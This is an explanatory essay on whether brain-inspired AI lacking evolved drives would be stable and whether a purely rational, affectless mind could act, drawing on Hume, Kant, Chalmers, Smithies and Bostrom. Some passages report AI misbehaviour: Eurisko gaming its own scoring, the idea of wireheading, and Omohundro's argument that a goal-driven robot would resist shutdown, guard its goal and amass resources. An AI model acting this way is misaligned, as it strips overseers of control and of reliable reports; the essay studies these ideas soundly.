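# Would an AI modelled on the brain but without its evolved drives be stable, and could a purely rational mind exist?

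## What the two claims say and what their terms mean

Natural selection gave human brains hunger, fear, affection, a concern for status and many biases, which are sometimes called evolutionary baggage. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what a mind without this baggage would be like. Some expect it to reason more clearly and otherwise work much as before. Others expect it to stop functioning, or never to function at all. Philosophers were arguing about reason and passion long before computers existed, but the argument now matters to engineers who plan to build AI by imitating the brain, because they must decide what to do about the parts that produce cravings and fear when they copy the parts that learn.

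Two claims run through the debate, and people often treat them as one.

The claim about brain-like AI is that such a system would be unstable if its makers left out the evolved drives or copied the brain with errors. Leaving out a drive such as hunger removes a source of motivation, while a bad copy may keep the source but damage it. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, doubts that there are nearly as many stable designs for a mind as some of his colleagues suppose. He recommends giving an AI moral emotions that it cannot edit, much as people cannot switch off guilt or shame. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of artificial agents, warns that a digital mind made from a human template might inherit that person's goals, but the copying or later upgrades could easily corrupt them.

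The claim about rationality is that a purely rational mind could not work. It is the broader of the two because it covers any mind, brain-like or not. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that "pure rationality" can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and objectives. Her point concerns human minds and a lack of evidence, so it does not prove that no purely rational mind could exist. *Getting Emotional* (2018), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, argues more simply that reason can tell you how to get A if you want it, but gives you no reason to want it.

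Gros (2011) argues more fully, in *Emotional control*, that any advanced intelligence has to choose one course of action from countless possible ones with limited information, time and computing power. He calls this the motivational problem. In animals, he argues, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin solve it. They spread through large regions of the brain and shift it from one mode to another, such as from concentrating on a task to looking around for something new. He connects their activity with emotion, and he finds it implausible that a highly intelligent robot would wait without emotion until its boss called. But he sets aside the question of how emotion feels. His argument requires a control system that sets priorities, and it leaves open whether a machine with one would feel anything.

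On the opposing view, a reasoning system does need a goal, but the goal can come from anywhere. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but doesn't determine the goal. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games, says that people decide on their own goals, whereas a computer's goal is ordinarily specified by someone outside it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes an intermediate position, accepting that intelligence needs motivation, meaning something that ranks situations as better or worse, but denying that the motivation has to come from a living body.

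AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is often cited in this debate. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that AlphaGo uses no emotional mechanisms. It also reports a worry that an AI with negative emotions might attend to its own internal state at the expense of its task. AlphaGo is consistent with Gros's view, since he grants that specialised programs do well with a goal that someone else has written down. The two sides disagree about general-purpose minds. Gros doubts that anyone could write down a single long-term goal for such a mind, or that the mind could work out in time what the goal required.

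### Feeling, reward and utility

*Affect* is feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant, such as pain, joy or fear. "Sentience" is a poor substitute because it is ambiguous. Chalmers points out in *Sentience and Moral Status* that some people use it for consciousness of any kind, some for pleasant and unpleasant feeling, and some for the capacity to respond to the senses. A being that consciously saw a blue sky but could never be pleased or displeased by anything would be sentient in the first sense but not the second. The terms "conscious" and "capable of affect" are clearer.

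*Reward*, in machine learning, is a number. A robot vacuum cleaner might receive +1 for each patch of dirt it picks up and −10 for falling down the stairs. In *reinforcement learning* a program, usually called an agent, takes in its situation, acts, receives a reward, and repeats the cycle many times over. It may begin by acting more or less at random. After each round it adjusts itself so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that it learns to increase is normally a running total in which later rewards count for less:

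r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward each situation brings. A programmer writes the robot's reward function. An animal's came from evolution and consists of the animal's innate drives. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the human one roughly as "pain is bad, and eating when hungry is good".

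The arithmetic does not imply that the vacuum cleaner enjoys anything. Even in people, it is an open question how far enjoyment drives behaviour. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Suri suggests that the conscious feeling of being motivated may accompany an action without causing it.

A *utility function* also assigns numbers, but to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that staying dry with empty hands is worth 10 to you, staying dry with an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and taking it has 8, so you take it. With a 10% chance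 of rain, the figures are 9 and 8, so you leave it at home.

Gros uses chess to show how much the choice of function affects behaviour. You want to beat a rival, but you may want to lose to your small daughter without her noticing. You play quite different moves in the two games, even though your knowledge of chess is the same.

Reward and utility are easy to confuse. Reward is a signal the agent receives, whereas utility can depend on the state of the world, whether or not any signal reports it. For example, a cleaner who wants the room to be clean and one who wants a tick on the inspector's form will behave the same way as long as the inspector is careful.

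The term "goal" also needs defining. Mitchell revives an old complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used "wishful mnemonic" for labels like GOAL or UNDERSTAND that programmers give to pieces of code and then take as evidence of what the code does. The safest reading of a program's "goal" is the result that its choices tend to bring about across a range of circumstances.

### Two meanings of "purely rational"

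A "purely rational" mind can mean one that has no affect. Chalmers calls an imagined being that consciously perceives and thinks but has no affect a philosophical Vulcan. The phrase can also mean a mind whose goals all came from reasoning, so that it began with no wants and worked out what to pursue by thought alone.

We can assume that a chess program has no affect, but its goal of winning came from a programmer rather than from its own reasoning. Conversely, we can at least imagine a person who reached all her aims by argument and is still miserable when she fails. So showing that an unfeeling system can act would not show that a mind could reason its way to its first goal.

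The arguments for the claim about rationality also divide into those about goals and those about feeling. *Getting Emotional* is about where goals come from. Chalmers quotes a remark by Kant about feeling, which says that rational beings without the capacity for pleasure and displeasure would know every object but would not be moved to act by any of them.

When a reader asked whether highly rational people would be less emotional, the philosopher Stairs (2008) replied that this follows only if "rationality" already means something opposed to emotion, which he thought was a dubious definition. That definition makes a purely rational mind unemotional by stipulation, so it doesn't show which minds could exist.

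Bostrom avoids the word "rational" for a related reason. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He illustrates the difference with an imaginary man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still plan flawlessly. A critic could therefore prove that a fully rational mind must have feelings, or must have decent values, without refuting the orthogonality thesis.

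### Three kinds of brain-inspired AI

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes *whole-brain emulation* as the attempt to achieve software intelligence "by copying the function of biological nervous systems into software". *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes emulating a human by scanning a particular person's brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. If this worked, the result would resemble that person, including their drives and flaws, so missing drives would hardly be a concern, but copying errors would be.

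Other systems borrow only a few of the brain's mechanisms. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of a 2013 program from the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games. The program replayed stored experiences, much as the hippocampus (a brain structure important for memory) replays past events. It also learned from the difference between predicted and actual rewards, a method that resembles one account of dopamine's role in the brain.

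Eth calls an AI neuromorphic when it borrows enough from the brain to be generally intelligent. (The word also names a type of computer hardware, as *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* explains.) LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* describes this as the least safe route, because it lacks both the faithful copy of human values that an emulation would carry and the clean design that might allow theoretical guarantees. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that researchers would have to pass through such partial understanding on their way to a full emulation. These arguments concern safety and don't show that such an AI would be unstable, since a very unsafe system could still pursue a terrible goal with perfect steadiness.

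The remaining kind combines a new reward function with a learning algorithm like that of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. This kind follows from Byrnes's division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a mostly inborn Steering Subsystem. An engineer might reproduce the learning but replace evolved drives such as hunger and loneliness with a new drive, for example by rewarding the AI when warehouse shelves are well stocked.

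A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, fits none of these descriptions. Its makers train a large network to predict the next fragment of text in a huge amount of writing. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to give answers that people or automatic checks score well. Nobody scanned a brain to make it. Mitchell calls the biological inspiration for its "neurons" loose and the differences vast, and if that inspiration counted as borrowing brain mechanisms, nearly every neural network would qualify. The later training gives the model something like a new reward function, but that function acts on a text predictor, not on a copy of the cortex's algorithm.

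A language model learns from human writing, which is full of fear, ambition and love and can shape the model's output a great deal. Human drives produced that writing, but learning from it does not by itself give the model those drives.

### Four senses of "stable"

*Staying active* means that the mind keeps acting. For example, a retired man with no appointments still gets up and digs his garden. Gros's inert robot in the corner illustrates the opposite.

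*Consistent choice* means that a mind's preferences at one time do not contradict each other. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to cheese, and cheese to soup has inconsistent preferences, because whichever dish she gets, she would rather have another.

*Lasting goals* stay the same over time unless there is reason to change them. A girl who decides at seventeen to become a doctor and still wants to at twenty-seven has a lasting goal, even if she has changed her mind many times about which university to attend, since that was only a means. Bostrom similarly distinguishes subgoals, which an agent will routinely revise as it learns, from final goals, which it normally has reason to protect because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. John Danaher's commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that Bostrom's replies to critics of the orthogonality thesis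 rely on final goals that are "dynamically stable", which is stability in this sense.

*Intact reward* means that the mind does not tamper with the signal that measures how well it is doing, as a dieter would by winding back the dial on his bathroom scales. In AI, the extreme case is usually called wireheading, which means obtaining the reward signal directly, without doing what it was meant to reward. Waser retells an early example from Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One rule reached almost the top score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture.

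None of these guarantees the others. A mind that gives every possible outcome a utility of zero passes the test of consistent choice, because it has no preferences that could contradict each other, but it also has no reason to act. A man who has wanted heroin every day for twenty years has a lasting goal and pursues it with energy and invention, but the drug acts directly on his brain's reward system, so his reward is not intact. Somebody who lives for sailing this month and chess the next, and cannot say why, may be busy and consistent on any given day, but his goals don't last.

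The two claims tend to rely on different senses of "stable". People who doubt that a purely rational mind could work mostly worry that it would not stay active. People who fear a botched copy of the brain mostly worry about whether its goals would last or its reward would be intact.

### What each kind of evidence could show

Philosophical argument can show whether a description of a mind contradicts itself. For example, if wanting something is just feeling a certain way about it, then an agent without affect is impossible, and no experiment is needed to show this. Formal models show what must be true of any agent that satisfies their stated assumptions. They are most useful for studying consistent choice and lasting goals, but they cannot show whether a machine that is actually built will satisfy those assumptions.

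Neuroscience can identify which parts of a brain supply its drives, though a different part might do the same job in a machine. Patients who have lost emotion or drive are the closest human examples of a mind without them, and their cases are mainly evidence about whether such a mind would stay active and choose well. These cases need careful interpretation because most of the patients' brains developed with the lost function intact, and injuries rarely affect only one system. In animals, researchers can interfere with one system while trying to spare its neighbours, which gives much stronger evidence about causes. Animals can't report how they feel, so conclusions about affect have to rest on their behaviour.

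Simulated agents can show that a kind of mind is possible, but not that it is impossible. A single artificial agent that kept going without built-in needs would refute the claim that no mind could. A hundred such agents that stopped would not prove the claim, because they might just have been badly designed. The claim that a brain-like AI *would* be unstable is harder to refute this way, because it can be read as a claim about what usually happens, which one stable system would not disprove.

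Unlike the other evidence, language models are artificial systems with broad abilities that people can question and observe at length. Their behaviour over long tasks bears on lasting goals and on intact reward. But they are not copies of the brain, so whether they are steady or erratic does not show whether a plan to copy the brain would work.

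## Can a mind that feels nothing be moved to act?

*Getting Emotional* argues that reason can tell you how to get something but can't make you want it. This argument goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who made it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), mainly in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume wanted to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never hold a passion back. By "passion" he meant any desire, aversion or emotion, however mild.

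### Hume's argument

His case runs roughly as follows.

1. Reason does two jobs. It works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it learns from experience what causes what.
2. Working out relations between ideas never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.
3. Knowing what causes what doesn't move people either, unless they already care about the cause or the effect. The prospect of pain or pleasure makes us want to avoid a thing or get it, and reasoning then shows us how.
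4. So reason alone never produces an action.
5. Only an impulse can hold back another impulse. Since reason supplies none, it can't resist a passion.

This is why Hume says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thinks that when people feel a conflict between reason and desire, the conflict is really between two passions.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about causes. Suppose you learn that a certain berry cures warts. You'll pick it if you have warts and hate them, but not if you care about neither warts nor berries. Hume does allow that a fact can arouse a passion. Hearing that there is a bakery round the corner can make a man want bread, but only if he is already hungry.

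Hume's second argument is that a passion can't contradict reason because it can't be true or false. Reason discovers what is true or false, and only something that represents the world can be either. Hume claims that being angry represents nothing, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall represents nothing. We call a passion unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a mistake. A man who longs for a fruit he believes is delicious stops longing for it when you convince him that it isn't. Without such a mistake, Hume says, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He repeats the argument about truth in a later section, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, where he calls reason "perfectly inert".

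This second argument is less convincing. If you are angry with your brother for denting the car, your anger seems to be about your brother and the car, whereas your height isn't about anything. But the first argument doesn't depend on the second.

If the first argument works, no mind could get all its goals from reasoning, because it could never arrive at the first one. The argument still allows for a mind that got its goal from somewhere else, however odd the goal. Hume is close to Bostrom here, since a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched might still be an excellent planner.

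It is much less clear that the argument counts against a mind without *feeling*. Hume thought that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we hardly notice them and are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". He thought people mistake these passions for reason because neither produces noticeable emotion. He later wrote that what people commonly call reason is "a general and a calm passion". On this view, a tired father who stays up to fill in a school form is moved by a calm passion that is stronger than his wish to go to bed, rather than by reason.

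Hume writes of little emotion rather than none, and he does trace many desires to the prospect of pain or pleasure. But he also says that an injured man may want revenge quite apart from any pleasure or advantage it would bring him. What the argument needs is a state that pushes the person towards acting. None of the premises requires that state to feel like anything in particular. (The modern doctrine that bears his name, on which beliefs never motivate without desires, may not even be his. *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* concludes that he cannot take part in the present-day debates about it.)

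Hume's list of what reason does also leaves out judging what is worth doing. Perhaps you can reach the judgement "I ought to visit her in hospital" by reasoning. If so, the list is incomplete, and we have to ask whether that judgement could move you to go.

Hume distinguished knowing virtue from conforming the will to it, and challenged his opponents to prove that the first leads to the second in every well-disposed mind. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says that reason *must* move us. It gives much less support to the claim that reason *cannot* move us, because Hume insists in the same passage that only experience can tell us what causes what. By that standard, nobody can know by reasoning alone that a judgement never causes an action in any mind.

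### Kant's disagreement with Hume

Chalmers quotes a remark by Immanuel Kant that sounds like support for Hume. Kant describes rational beings who know all objects "without being moved by them", and adds that more knowledge would make no difference, because everything "would be the same to them". Such a being could predict exactly how a fire would spread through a house without minding whether it did.

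Yet Kant rejected Hume's conclusion in his published ethics. He held that reason can be practical, meaning that it can determine what someone does without relying on a prior desire. A shopkeeper might give a child the right change to protect his reputation, but he might also do it only because he sees that he ought to. Kant did give feeling a part in this, since he thought that people feel respect for the moral law. But he regarded that respect as an effect of recognising the law, whereas Hume would have looked for a passion that was already there.

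The two positions can fit together, at least for human beings. Reason might supply the motive and then work through a feeling it produces, in which case someone incapable of feeling would know her duty but not act on it. But Kant also thought that God's will conforms to the moral law without any feeling of respect, so he probably didn't think that every possible will depends on feeling. The remark about pleasure comes from students' notes on his lectures on metaphysics, and his published ethics is a better guide to his view of the will.

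### Whether such a mind is possible

Hume and Kant don't separate the questions of whether a conscious mind without feeling is possible, whether it would do anything, and whether it would have any reason to do what it did. Chalmers invented his philosophical Vulcans for an argument in ethics, but they help here because they lack affect and keep as much of the rest of a mind as possible.

A philosophical Vulcan has no affect, unlike the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who have ordinary emotions that they have learned to control but lose control of every few years. She won't order chocolate cake for pleasure, and she won't lose her temper when the waiter drops it. But Chalmers believes that she can have projects, such as advancing science or helping the people around her. As far as he knows, no human is like this, though some people feel no physical pain and others take hardly any pleasure in anything.

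Similar characters had appeared before. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson described the Aldebaranians, who have no affect but have inner states that work much like desires. These states combine with information about their surroundings to make them move in ways that look purposeful. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and passionately interested in the local weather. They have emotions and desires, but they can't behave in any way and aren't disposed to try. A few years later, Peter Carruthers added Phenumb, who feels pain but has no affect connected with desire.

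Strawson thought that the Aldebaranians do not really want anything, because he held that a creature incapable of any affect can have no genuine conscious desire. The Weather Watchers have plenty of desires but do not act on them. His two inventions therefore separate feeling from action in both directions, and much of the later argument has been about whether feeling or action deserves the name "desire".

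One objection to the possibility of Vulcans is that every conscious state is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that many perceptions and thoughts seem to be neither, and that a scale from negative to positive ought to have a neutral point. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, considers the narrower objection that any mind clever enough to do science would have feelings of mental effort, of curiosity, or of thoughts coming easily. He agrees that human thinking is full of such feelings. But he thinks it would be hard to show the same of every possible mind, because that would require establishing a link between thinking and feeling that doesn't depend on how humans work.

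Neutral moments in an ordinary life are weaker evidence than Chalmers suggests. The person who looks blankly at a grey wall can still feel plenty at other times, and perhaps she could not look at the wall that way if she had never felt anything. But nobody in this dispute has found a contradiction in the idea of a Vulcan, and Smithies, Chalmers's main opponent on the subject, grants in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status* that the definition is coherent. That makes Vulcans possible in the philosopher's sense. This doesn't establish whether evolution could produce one or an engineer could build one.

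### Whether it would act

Chalmers argues that a Vulcan would act because she makes judgements about value. She judges that curing malaria is important, believes that a certain experiment would help, and so carries it out. He says this is how desires normally work, even though no affect is involved.

If we built a mind in which the judgement "this is the most valuable thing to do" reliably set off the action, it would act without feeling anything, whether or not Hume was right about motivation. A follower of Hume will complain that this begs the question, since Hume denied that a judgement can move a mind by itself. But he has two ways to describe such a mind. He can say that the judgement moved it by itself, in which case Hume was wrong, or that the link between judgement and action is a very calm passion, in which case Hume was right but his passions need not involve any feeling.

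Chalmers also points out that people do many ordinary things without any feeling that they can detect, such as signalling before turning left or putting the cap back on a pen. These cases show that an action can happen without affect at the time, but not that its motive is independent of affect altogether. You may signal because you once got a fright at a junction, or because a driving instructor shouted at you. Chalmers adds that neuroscientists distinguish between systems for motivation and liking, each of which can operate without the other. If motivation can occur without affect, he says, it is hard to see why it could not occur in a being with no capacity for affect. This inference is reasonable, but it extrapolates from creatures that do have that capacity.

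In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies ties desire to pleasure but still agrees with Chalmers that Vulcans could act.

Smithies argues against the *motivational theory of desire*. On that theory, desiring something just means tending to do whatever you think would help bring it about, so a Vulcan who builds a laboratory to cure malaria desires a cure. Smithies proposes a *hedonic theory* instead. To desire something is to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it, or at least to be disposed to feel these things. The pleasure has to be in the thing you imagine. If a quirk of your nerves made your toes tingle pleasantly whenever you imagined rain, that would not mean you wanted it to rain.

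Smithies refers to imagining because an earlier version of the theory, which he finds in Strawson, has trouble with some desires. On that version, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe you have it. Charlotte, for example, wants to watch a sport called bossaball again, but only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. Once she finds out either way, she loses interest. She isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will watch the game, but she still wants to watch it, and she feels pleasure now when she imagines it.

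One of Smithies's arguments for the theory concerns self-knowledge. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel. If a desire were just a tendency to act, he argues, you would have to infer your own desires from evidence, much as you do a friend's. This has some appeal as an account of people. But the argument is weaker for minds unlike ours, because a Vulcan might know her aims in another way, such as by asking herself what she judges worth doing.

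Smithies also uses the philosopher David Lewis's example of a madman whose pain feels just as ours does but has quite different effects. Smithies supposes that the pain makes him hold his hand over a flame for longer. According to Smithies, the man wants the pain to stop even though he is motivated to prolong it. The Weather Watchers, by contrast, have desires but no motivation to act at all.

Motivation can also occur without desire. Smithies discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a man who does his duty for its own sake. Suppose this man feels no pleasure at the thought of doing his duty and no displeasure at the thought of neglecting it. On the hedonic theory, he has no desire to do it. Smithies accepts this and says the man acts because he believes the action is right. Smithies therefore rejects the doctrine that every action requires a desire.

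That concession counts against the claim that a purely rational mind would be inert. If belief can move the dutiful man without any feeling, it could presumably move a Vulcan too. Smithies thinks she would have no desires, but he allows that she might be motivated to advance science, build a family or make money.

To a large extent, the two philosophers are disagreeing about what "desire" means. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Chalmers draws a similar line between affective and non-affective desires. A Vulcan could have desires in the behavioural sense but, if attraction is a feeling, she could not be genuinely attracted to anything. Once we describe her this way, there is little left to dispute about how she would act.

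### Taking away motivation as well

A mind that thinks but has no motivation is at the far end of the scale. Chalmers calls this a pure thinker, but in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) he defines pure thinkers by their lack of senses instead. They have never had sight, hearing or bodily sensation, and they have no mental images. He compares them with a man whom the philosopher Avicenna imagined in the eleventh century. The man comes into existence fully grown and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they cannot touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure of his own existence.

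Chalmers's example is a mind that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that we can conceive of this mind without any apparent contradiction, so we should take it to be possible unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be that all thinking depends on a hidden process that requires senses, but he sees no good candidate for such a process. Under this definition, the arithmetical mind could still badly want to find its proof.

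In his article on moral status, Chalmers also imagines removing motivation, and he becomes more hesitant. Judging is something a mind does, and a thinker who moves from one theorem to another seems to want to go on thinking. If so, it still has some motivation. Perhaps a more extreme thinker could have no desire to think, "just a brute disposition to think", but Chalmers is not sure that this is possible.

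It is hard to say how the arithmetical mind would choose its next thought. After proving that 7 is prime, it could prove that 11 is prime, then 13, and so on for ever, or it could look for a pattern among the primes. If it regards no line of thought as better than any other, something else must settle which comes next. This is Gros's motivational problem applied to thoughts instead of actions. A fixed order would solve it. For example, the mind could work through every provable statement, starting with the shortest. It would then stay active in a sense, but it would spend nearly all its time on trivial statements like 5 = 5 and be of little use for mathematics.

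So a mind does seem to need motivation to think well, if motivation means only something that ranks one option above another. The arguments that it also needs to feel are much weaker.

### Whether it would have reasons

A person can act without having any reason to. The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated this with a man, usually called Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn says the disposition may explain why he turned on the radio in the kitchen, but it doesn't make turning it on sensible.

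Radioman's action isn't a reflex. As Smithies describes him, he wouldn't press the button if he thought somebody had wired it to explosives. He tries to turn on radios and uses his beliefs to succeed, so he meets the motivational theory's conditions for desiring it. Smithies argues that he has no such desire:

1. If you desire something for its own sake, you have at least some reason to go after it. Someone who prefers gin to vodka has a reason to order gin, though not a good enough one if he learns that the bottle contains petrol.
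2. Radioman has no reason at all to turn on radios.
3. So he has no desire to turn them on for their own sake, even though he is motivated to do it.

Smithies thinks Radioman lacks any feeling of attraction. If he took pleasure in the thought of a radio being on, he would have some reason to turn one on, just as feeling like doing a handstand can give you a good reason to do one. Smithies argues that pleasure can give someone a reason because it is not a mere sensation; to feel pleasure in something is already to evaluate it favourably. By this standard, a Vulcan is like Radioman in everything she does. She may work on a vaccine for forty years, but her motivation gives her no reason to do it.

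In reply, Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios and has some reason to do so, though not a very good one. His more important reply is that Vulcans are not much like Radioman, because they judge that what they are doing matters. The Vulcan at her laboratory bench believes that a vaccine would save lives and that saving lives is important, whereas Radioman has no such belief about radios. Quinn himself thought that this kind of belief was what Radioman lacked.

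Smithies answers this with a regress argument. Suppose Radioman came to believe that turning on radios was valuable. The belief can't justify his action unless he has good grounds for it, and if he does, those grounds justify the action and the belief only passes the justification on. The justification must therefore start with something other than a belief about value, and Smithies thinks it starts with a feeling.

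He also argues that we can have reasons without beliefs about value. Young children and animals act sensibly on their desires without a concept of value. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, does the right thing when he helps Jim escape from slavery, though he believes he ought to turn Jim in. These cases show that a belief about value isn't necessary for having a reason, but it could still be sufficient, and the Vulcan needs it to be.

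The argument therefore depends on the regress, and Chalmers has a good reply. The same reasoning would show that no mathematical belief is justified unless something other than belief justifies it. Philosophers have several familiar answers to that problem. Perhaps some beliefs need no further support, or intuitions support them, or beliefs support one another by fitting together. Chalmers sees no reason why these answers should work less well for beliefs about value than for beliefs about numbers.

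This reply shows that the regress is a problem for any mind, not only for Vulcans, but it leaves open where a Vulcan's first beliefs about value would come from. Many people are sure that pain is bad because they have been in pain, and a Vulcan never has. She could notice that others in pain scream and beg for it to stop, but neither philosopher settles whether she could conclude from this that pain is bad without having felt anything herself.

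But Smithies's own stopping point has a difficulty too. If Radioman woke up one day with a warm feeling about radios being on, but still didn't want to hear anything, Smithies would say that turning them on had become a little more sensible. Someone who found the old habit pointless might well think the new one more enjoyable but just as pointless.

A Vulcan could also have reasons even if Smithies is right about desire. His premise is that every desire for something in itself gives a reason. He points out that this allows for other reasons, such as moral ones, that don't depend on what anyone desires. A Vulcan on a riverbank might have a reason to throw a drowning man a rope simply because he is drowning. She would then also believe that she ought to throw it and, if the dutiful man is possible, be motivated enough to do so.

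Smithies is more convincing about bare dispositions, because it is hard to see why an urge should justify anything merely by being there. Chalmers has shown that a Vulcan need not consist only of bare dispositions. But this dispute is about justification, and a mind can be stable without it. Radioman stays active and reliably pursues a lasting goal, which is to turn on radios.

### Motivation and moral status

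The disagreement about desire affects whether Vulcans matter morally for their own sake. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. Smithies replies that destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous, even though a rainforest has no welfare of its own. He argues that a being matters in its own right only if things can go well or badly for it, which requires it to have desires. Since he denies that motivation without feeling amounts to desire, he concludes that nothing is good or bad for a Vulcan, including the goals she works hard to achieve.

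The philosopher Luke Roelofs proposes a middle position called *motivational sentientism*, on which a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. As Shepherd sets out the argument, a being has moral status only if it has interests that matter morally, its interests must be able to motivate it, and motivation of the relevant sort requires consciousness. This view includes Vulcans but excludes philosophical zombies, which are imagined beings that function as we do but have no conscious experience. Chalmers prefers it to Smithies's view but suspects it still excludes too much, because he thinks killing a pure thinker with no motivation would be a very serious wrong.

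Shepherd attacks the claim that the relevant sort of motivation requires consciousness. If a Vulcan can have goals without feeling anything about them, he asks, why couldn't a zombie have them too? Roelofs answers that a zombie misleads us by claiming to have feelings it lacks. So Shepherd imagines a zombie version of a Vulcan, which makes no such claims and asks us only to respect its plans. He finds no good reason to empathize with the conscious Vulcan but not with this zombie. Chalmers can still say that goals count only when a conscious being has them, which is roughly his view, though he calls his opinions about zombies unsettled. But then consciousness, rather than motivation, explains why the Vulcan matters morally and the zombie doesn't.

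## What formal models say about a rational agent's goals

Radioman has a lasting goal, but nothing in Quinn's example explains why he would keep it if he could rewire himself. He might delete it or replace it with an urge to turn on lamps. Formal models can help here because they specify what an agent believes, how it scores outcomes and how it chooses, so a mathematician can prove what any such agent would do. The equations don't include feelings, so the results apply to a Vulcan as much as to a person, provided the assumptions fit.

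### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

He qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to an agent's decisions to count as its own, so a sentence about world peace in a file that the program never opens would not qualify. Some combinations of intelligence and goals also wouldn't last. A clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid could exist, but it might not stay clever for long if it could alter itself. The thesis therefore allows for a mind with any goal but doesn't imply that the mind will keep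 it.

"Possible" here means logically possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that someone who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might still find it hard to give it a particular goal. The thesis also doesn't imply anything about how common each kind of mind would be. A bridge player can be dealt thirteen spades, but the odds against it are about 635 billion to one. Bostrom does think an AI that calculates the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a claim about engineering and needs separate evidence.

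So the thesis implies that a highly intelligent mind could care only about pi, but it is compatible with the view that a brain-like AI, built by the methods engineers are likely to use, would probably be unstable.

Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view of motivation, though it would support the thesis. Even if Hume was wrong and believing that something is good can move a person by itself, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override the belief, as a smoker lights up while believing that he ought to stop. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing much like our beliefs and desires. The second possibility is the most disputable, since some philosophers would say that a sufficiently intelligent agent is bound to discover what is good. Bostrom answers that fully grasping moral facts, if there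 are any, might take some faculty that planning and prediction don't need.

### Instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that we can predict some of what an intelligent machine would do even if it could want almost anything. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

1. The robot takes whatever action it expects to lead to the most good chess.
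2. If somebody switches it off, it will play no more chess.
3. So it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
4. If somebody changes its goal to playing draughts, it will play draughts in future instead of chess.
5. So it also has a reason to protect its goal.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's conference talk on the paper, adds that the robot would seek energy, matter and computing power because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro was surprised by how much resistance the argument met. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) mentions that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

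Bostrom's more general version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some means increase the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge, like hunger. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

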